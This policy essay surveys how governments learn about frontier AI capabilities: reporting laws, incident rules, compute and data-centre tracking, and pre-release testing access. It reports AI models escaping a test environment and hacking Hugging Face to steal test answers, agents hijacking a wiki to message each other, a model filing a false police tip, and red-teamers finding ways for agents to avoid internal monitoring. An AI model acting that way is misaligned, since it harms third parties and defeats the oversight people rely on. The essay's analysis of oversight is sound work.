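For about a year, the federal government required some AI developers to report on their models under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model above the order's compute threshold, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how they were protecting it, who held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm. Until official guidance arrived, companies had to share any results they had on dangers listed in the order, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and the ability of a model to copy itself.

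In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent procedure. A company that planned such training within the next six months would notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 7 days to answer any follow-up. After reporting, a company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to report. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

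On paper, this requirement suited a government looking for dangerous abilities better than any later American law. Companies had to report once they planned to train a model, whether or not they would release it, and they had to answer questions about specific dangers. But they had to report results only from tests they had run, so a company that had not tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results on that danger to report.

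States have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

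SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which most reporting laws leave out. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes in writing. On a three-month schedule, a summary about Mythos Preview could easily have arrived after the announcement. The summaries also cover only the assessments the developer chose to make. Even so, an official reading them in sequence might notice a company becoming less sure of its conclusions, as Anthropic did about automated AI research.

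A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with billions in revenue, the European maximum is much higher.

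New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for these developers, so officials will at least have a list of the companies that must report. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, addresses false reports more directly by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can check what a company has told the state against its internal records, which readers of a California summary cannot see.

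### China

China has gone furthest in making a report a condition of release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually through a provincial office. Officials can ask for changes before they accept the filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

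For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 calls for the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs to prepare questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Most of the 31 risks concern what the model says, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights.

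Such a filing documents a model's refusals well but reveals little about its abilities. A model that could break into a corporate network would pass if it answered the test questions acceptably. The measures also exempt research and any service not offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally indefinitely without filing. China's regulator has more control over release dates than any Western agency, but it uses that control mainly for purposes other than identifying highly consequential capabilities.

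### Incidents as evidence of ability

Developers can report only the abilities they know about, but an accident sometimes reveals one that nobody had tested for. Incident reports are therefore useful to governments for finding new abilities as well as for assigning blame. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

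The best example so far comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, two of its models broke out of their test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Tests on simulated networks had not shown whether models could break into a working company whose staff were watching. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack after the models had got in.

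The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published an account of the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But on July 31, senior Commission officials told Reuters and other reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In a version of the story on Euronext, one official said that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public".

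So the Commission did hear first, though the officials did not say how much earlier. Benifei's complaint is fair about Parliament, which had no channel of its own and heard nothing from the Commission. The episode also shows the limits of requiring only developers to report. For at least five days, the victim knew about an attack by an autonomous AI agent but could not tell anyone whose agent it was.

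Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, which range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other harms.

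It is much less clear which incidents count as serious. In September, security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May 2026 and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company had filed no formal incident report. The article suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty to report narrowly.

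Accounts conflict about another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed that a report existed but would not say when it had arrived. The second account has the better source, but since the takeover happened in the spring, it doesn't show whether OpenAI met the deadline.

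The AI Act may also not cover models that escape during testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies to a model that leaves a closed test and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If that is right, the exemption covers the wrong period, because developers test hacking skills hardest before release and an escape is likely to be most informative then.

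The second failure was smaller, and no reporting law would have prevented it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the episode on October 9, along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip that nobody acted on falls far short of California's definition of a critical safety incident. More importantly, California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can be slow to report without breaking the law. None of the American deadlines described here sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

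### Whistleblowers

A developer's own staff are well placed to notice a false or incomplete report because they see the test results and use the model months before outsiders do. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Under SB 53, developers may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give the person who reports one monthly updates on their response.

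These protections are limited. California's cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who happens to find a worrying result has less protection. An employee may also not know that a result is unusual, or that the company left it out of a report. Whistleblowing works better when a company is hiding what it knows, but often nobody in the company has understood a new ability yet.

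### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

Laws so far mostly require developers to report to a regulator. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed that reports should reach the people who could defend against the danger. They based this on how security researchers handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and often a coordinating body, so that the maker has time to fix it before criminals learn of it.

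Under one proposal, a "finder", usually a developer but possibly an outside researcher, would send evidence of a model's dangerous ability to a government coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would decide which reports deserve attention and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can investigate further and prepare for the danger. A report that a model can hack would go to people who protect networks, and one about pathogens would go to biosecurity specialists. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible.

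The United States now has something like this for cyberattack, but private companies run much of it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic was both finder and coordinator. It judged the ability dangerous, chose the defenders and gave them the model. The Commerce Department's testing centre can test models that developers volunteer, which is part of the coordinator's job. But no law required Anthropic to tell anyone, and nobody in government made sure that CISA got access. In Europe, the AI Office receives compulsory reports, but it was set up as a regulator, and the reporting rules described above don't require it to pass warnings to the people who patch software or run hospitals.

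The scheme would have helped most with this uneven access inside the government and less with an ability the developer had missed. It is also better suited to cyberattacks than to biological threats, because a software maker can fix a flaw in days, while a vaccine or a new rule for companies that sell DNA takes far longer.

### Objections

Companies can reasonably complain about duplicate reporting. One serious incident at a large developer could soon require a report to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within 5 days and to California within 15 days, and each defines an incident differently. Kyrychenko and colleagues, who reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, warn that a single decision can break several laws and bring separate penalties under each. The total burden should still be modest, because few companies are large enough to owe these reports and they already run most of the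 tests to decide whether to release a model. A shared template would remove much of the duplication without losing any information.

Protecting trade secrets is harder. A notice of planned training reveals to competitors how much a company is investing, and a full model report may reveal a good deal about its methods. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by letting companies redact what they publish and by exempting the reports they send to the state from its public-records law. The Defense Production Act likewise restricted what the Commerce Department could publish. But confidentiality rules don't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency, and unredacted reports on every frontier model would be a very attractive target. The best way for the agency to limit this risk is to collect less. Officials need to know that a model can write working exploits and how the developer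 tested this, but they rarely need the exploits or the training method, and they can ask for more if a result worries them.

The objection I find hardest to answer on the evidence so far would be that nobody in government can properly read the reports.

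## Finding models that nobody has reported

A reporting law is of little use against a foreign developer or a domestic one that ignores it. To learn of such a developer's model, a government has to rely on chip sellers, cloud companies, satellite operators, electricity suppliers, readers of research papers and spies, who each see part of what the developer does. Most of them can tell at best that someone has the means to train a large model, and the few who can tell what the model is able to do usually find out late.

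### Chip sales and export records

Chips leave the earliest trace, because a developer must obtain them before training starts. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements on AI, counts 20.2 million chips produced and traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It estimates that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest.

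Sales records show who bought the chips, but they become unreliable once a buyer resells or smuggles the chips. In 2024, US Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. No charges had been made public by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, and the suspicion may prove unfounded. Either way, an inquiry that takes more than two years is too slow to warn governments of a particular model.

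A new American rule should produce better records. Since November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are made. Officials can learn from each application who wants chips, and where, before the chips are exported.

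### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer can also rent chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. A cloud company would verify who owns and runs the customer, ask what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money is unclear. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total computing from the invoices and start the checks before the total reaches a threshold. They can also cut off a customer's access, which is an advantage over exporting chips because exported chips can't be recalled.

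Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined how much a cloud company could learn without reading a customer's code or data. The company knows how many chips the customer has and how they are connected, and it often records their power use and how heavily they are used. A frontier training run in 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly steady rate, with little internet traffic. In one set of experiments, on data from more than 3,000 jobs, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a cloud company would meet. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

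Customers can try to stay below a threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. When US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000, some customers similarly broke their payments into smaller ones. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below a threshold set just above what current models use. Few companies can supply that much. This argument holds for a developer at the frontier, but one a generation behind might need only two or three providers. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to catch such customers, though American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

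Many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. The data centre's owner then has little reason to report the developer, which may be the same company. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and whistleblower schemes for these cases.

Before it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The November 2026 rule revives part of this idea as an export control. It requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by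 the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to cover fairly modest training projects. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence, so by mid-February 2027 the Commerce Department should know much more about who rents American chips abroad. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, which gives customers a reason to describe other training runs as recommender work. The rule also does not reveal training runs on Chinese-made chips inside China.

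### Satellite images

Large data centres are easy to spot during construction. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, for example, covers about 3.5 square kilometres. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to map these sites and see when builders clear the land and add roofs. Sharper commercial images show the type and number of cooling units, and sometimes the number of fans on each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts combine these images with permit documents and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity.

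An observer can thus know of a site well before anyone trains a model there. The method works less well for small sites. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss obscure data centres, and that many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a lot of computing power. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much. From above, a data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

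### From power to training time

Once analysts know a site's power supply, they can estimate how quickly it could train a model of a given size. Take a 100 MW site full of H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each including a share of the server. If cooling and electrical losses add 10%, each chip needs 1.43 kilowatts:

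100 MW ÷ 1.43 kW ≈ 70,000 chips

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14, so the whole site performs about 2.8 × 10^19:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 42 days

The site could therefore reach the California threshold in six weeks and the European one in about four days. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

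| Assumption changed | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 42 days |
| Utilisation is 30% | 56 days |
| Utilisation is 50% | 33 days |
| Cooling and losses add 30% | 49 days |
| Half the chips serve customers instead | 84 days |
| Training uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles peak speed | 21 days |
| Chips are as efficient as those in Abilene | 26 days |

The last row uses figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that the Abilene site has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s and that its equipment draws 824 MW. That is about 60% more computing per megawatt than H100s provide.

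The errors multiply when several assumptions are wrong. With 30% utilisation and half the chips serving customers, the run would take almost four months. With efficient chips, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, it would take about ten days. The calculation is useful for deciding which sites could train a frontier model, but it cannot establish when a model was trained, because outsiders don't know when the run began.

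### How large a hidden data centre could be

A developer that wants to hide can choose a less conspicuous site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though it considers the larger size difficult to conceal. Its upper limit is about a million chips, the number it cannot account for. This limit is generous because it assumes that all the missing chips are in one place. A cluster with the power of a million H100s would need about as much electricity as the largest known AI data centres, which analysts have found easily.

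The figure of 100,000 matters more. A site that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation. With chips as efficient as those in Abilene, the site would draw about 90 MW, and Epoch AI says it may miss sites in that range.

Power companies could look for hidden sites on their own networks, but a factory or other heavy user of electricity can mask the chips' power use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that some American sites could conceal 20,000 chips drawing about 30 MW. If these were H100s, they would need about five months to reach 10^26 FLOP and two weeks to reach 10^25. A developer could also spread its chips across many sites, since about 235,000 American sites could each hide a group of 16. The paper calculates that if 130 of them did, inspectors visiting sites at random could find at least one with 95% probability by making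 fewer than 3,000 visits a year. Simple probability gives about 5,400 visits in total, so the search would take roughly two years. Such a search might deter a developer from breaking a treaty, but it is far too slow to warn anyone about a new model.

A state could power a secret site without the public grid. An aircraft carrier's reactors, for example, can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could possibly completely conceal a working underwater site equivalent to 100,000 H100s. However, large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, and satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would have a good chance of detecting the construction or maintenance. Underground sites are much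 easier to maintain but may be easier to detect once they are running.

### Papers, job adverts and leaderboards

Developers reveal a lot about their own work. Research papers describe new training methods, sometimes a year before a model makes them widely known, and job adverts can show that a company is hiring people to run a much larger cluster. Both are easy to collect and available early. But the company chooses what to publish, and an analyst has to find the few important papers among thousands. A lack of publications can also be informative. Barnett notes that fairly few researchers are able to advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

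Public leaderboards come closer to measuring ability. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and developers sometimes enter unreleased models under false names. In late April 2024, an unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there and impressed users with its reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4o about two weeks later and confirmed that it had been testing a version on the site under a similar name. Officials watching the site would have had about two weeks' notice of a strong general model, but they would have learned little about its ability to hack or to help with biological weapons, since users vote for whichever answers they like. Leaderboards also miss any model that its developer chooses not to enter.

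### Open-source intelligence on models in use

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists in areas such as AI security, weapons monitoring and human rights investigations. They considered two cases. In one, an AI agent escapes from its original setting and acquires money or computing power. In the other, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond its intended role. They give the second case priority because today's models already have the abilities it requires.

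They list 12 kinds of evidence and rate each for feasibility and value. They rank three first: conversations that users post online, unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers, and mismatches between what a system reports to its operators and what it does. The specialists placed most trust in two behavioural signs: doing far more than a task requires, and using the sophistication of a state-backed hacker for a trivial purpose. They thought round-the-clock activity was a poor sign because it is easy to imitate.

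Bollinger and colleagues conclude that such monitoring is partly feasible and worth building now, as a complement to other sources. They say that nobody can use public information to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most useful records belong to companies. They had no confirmed case to test their methods on. Outsiders can observe much less of agents that run entirely on their owner's hardware.

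They call the traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run frontier models the most reliable place to detect trouble. Their claim that monitors need no privileged access to watch this traffic looks too optimistic, because they also say that cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see it, and they ask for agreements to share the data. For a government looking for unreported models, the approach is also limited because it works only once a model is running and in contact with the outside world.

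### Intelligence services

Spies can obtain information that isn't public, such as a laboratory's internal test results or a conversation between its managers. They may also learn that a foreign developer is training a model it has told nobody about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, leaks and whistleblowers, as highly feasible and available within a year.

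Outsiders can't easily judge how well the services do this. *How to Catch a GPU* makes the same point about hidden data centres, because how large one can be without being found depends on what agencies can achieve by combining all their methods. Stated priorities are a little more informative. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection. But an agency could be good at catching people who steal American models while neglecting to assess how good foreign models are. Secret information also has to reach people who can interpret and use it, and an agency may misread a warning that it cannot share with outside specialists.

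### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is a useful test case because it hid very little. Its February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning described the reinforcement learning method it later used for its best-known model. On November 20 it released a preview of a reasoning model and said it rivalled OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics tests. A week later the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. On December 26 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, with a detailed technical report, and within days it was among the top ten models on Chatbot Arena.

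DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Anyone following DeepSeek's publications could have known two months earlier that it could build a reasoning model.

Physical monitoring would have added almost nothing in the case of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. By the power figures above, those chips needed about 3 MW, too little for an analyst to pick out the building in satellite images. V3 used 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third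 of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one in force at the time. DeepSeek's figures leave out its earlier experiments, and it may have had many more chips than it used for V3. But the reported chip-hours are consistent with that amount of training compute at about 33% utilisation.

The surprise therefore probably came from how people weighed the evidence. American policy had treated access to large numbers of advanced chips as the main limit on Chinese developers, and a good model trained on so few chips didn't fit that assumption. The signs were also scattered across technical papers and benchmark tables, and most politicians noticed them only after an app became popular and share prices fell. Intelligence analysts may have understood more than they could say in public. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies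 in South-East Asia to get around chip controls, but that was five months after the release. The cheapest improvement would have been to have a few technically trained officials read Chinese developers' papers and try their models as they appeared, as government testers later did.

### Why compute monitoring misses distilled models

Distillation makes unreported models harder to find, because most of the computing behind a distilled model went into training the teacher model. That training happened earlier and somewhere else, and it may have been legal and fully reported.

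DeepSeek showed how short the student model's own training run can be. Alongside R1, it released six small models, made by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples written largely by its own large models. The second-largest has 32 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training went through them twice, the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 8 × 10^9 tokens). One server with eight H100s could do that in less than six days at 40% utilisation, using little more than 11 kilowatts. A threshold low enough to catch this run would also catch a very large number of ordinary projects.

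A developer that trains a new model on a closed model's answers leaves a different trace, in the customer accounts of the company that runs the closed model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models in this way. A company can look for accounts that send unusually many systematic questions, but a careful customer can spread the questions over many accounts and disguise them as normal use. If the developer instead collects answers from an open-weight model running on its own computers, no outside company sees the questions. Officials will then usually learn what the new model can do only by finding and testing it.

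### Privacy and sovereignty

Cloud companies' customers may object that these checks would expose trade secrets. Egan and Heim answer that the scheme needs only billing data, which cloud companies already hold. Heim and colleagues would limit disclosure further by having cloud companies report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This meets most of the objection, but a cloud company that cannot look inside a job can tell only how large it is, not whether the model is learning something harmless or learning to break into networks.

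Foreign governments have a stronger complaint, because American cloud companies serve customers all over the world and under these schemes would report other countries' companies to Washington. These governments have some reason to be suspicious. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some of the information. Allies could plausibly accept this, but China, where American officials most want to look, would not.

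Strict rules in one country may also drive customers to another. Heim and colleagues propose a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to members with adequate checks, but admit that this would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making those chips. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion may similarly face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Such pressure could lead to better records in Malaysia or Brazil, but it could also encourage buyers to switch to Chinese chips, whose sales American officials cannot track.

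## Getting access to a model before release

While a developer has the only copies of a new model, officials can test it only if the developer gives them access, either by agreement or because the law compels it. The American and British governments rely mainly on agreement. The European Union has had legal powers to demand access since August 2026, but its cybersecurity agency seems to have negotiated access to the models it is testing.

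### Kinds of access

A government's access to a model can range from an ordinary customer account to working in the developer's office. Deeper access lets evaluators answer more questions about the model, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

| What testers get | Questions they can answer | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as a customer | What can a typical user get from the model? How well do the safeguards work? | Abilities hidden by the safeguards |
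| A version without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past them? | Why an attempt failed |
| Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | How close did a failed attempt come? Are there signs that the model recognised the test? | Reasoning that the model doesn't write out |
| Further training | How much more ability could a skilled attacker bring out? | What happens inside the model |
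| The weights (the model's parameters) | Which internal processes produce an answer? Do the developer's results hold up on other computers? | How the company uses the model |
| Staff inside the company | Do more capable models exist? Are the company's own tests and monitoring sound? | Anything the company keeps from them |

Removing the safeguards matters because a refusal can look like a lack of skill. Suppose that a model refuses 5% of requests at random, and that one refusal ends an attempt. In a 32-step attack with one request per step, only 0.95^32, or 19%, of attempts would get to the end without a refusal, however good the model was at hacking. Developers often give the US testing centre, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

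Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers interpret its failures. A model that planned an attack correctly but misread a tool's output may succeed once someone fixes the tool, while a model with no workable plan probably won't. Companies often hide this reasoning from customers, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. Letting testers train the model further matters most when a developer plans to release the weights, because attackers could then do the same.

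Testers can learn a lot without the model's weights. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that the company supplied models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and access to its internal safety monitoring models. This access lets testers check separately whether a model can give dangerous help and whether the safeguards would stop it.

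Testing a finished model can't answer questions about the company that built it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR described how two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began.

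### What developers ask in return

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It lists the protections that developers can expect when they give the US government access to a model. These cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

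Secrecy protects an unreleased product and the methods behind it. An agency that holds a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that an agency's files on models and cyber threats are also a target.

A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers connect to it. But then the developer's staff may be able to see the testers' questions, which is a problem if the questions are classified. CAISI's agreements therefore also allow testing in classified environments.

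Limits on use are sensitive when the agency testing a model might also want to use it. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and the agency's own hackers would have obvious uses for a model that finds software flaws. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Schaefer (2026) recounts in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic had already clashed with the federal government by resisting some military uses of its models. A developer in that position would want the government to promise in writing that it will use the test copy only for testing.

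### Voluntary agreements in the United States

CAISI gets access through agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta and Amazon were not among these five companies.

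The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial record for an agency that cannot require companies to hand over their models. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, including its management of these agreements. A new administration could drop the work, and a company could presumably stop cooperating.

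The June order created another route, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with NIST only consulting. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. The centre is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It was expected to keep evaluating models.

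The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

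The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview and given its partners the model on April 7, the government could have started testing on March 8, twelve days after the company's own staff began using it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still comply with the order.

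The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore can't use that section to make approval a condition of release. They keep their powers under other laws, such as the power the Commerce Department used in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5.

Companies therefore have reason to take a voluntary request seriously. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and the company agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies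 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House nevertheless described participation as voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. An official would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Three sources told Axios that the White House would not make the framework public and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios expected it to set the rules for the 30-day access period, including the protections for developers.

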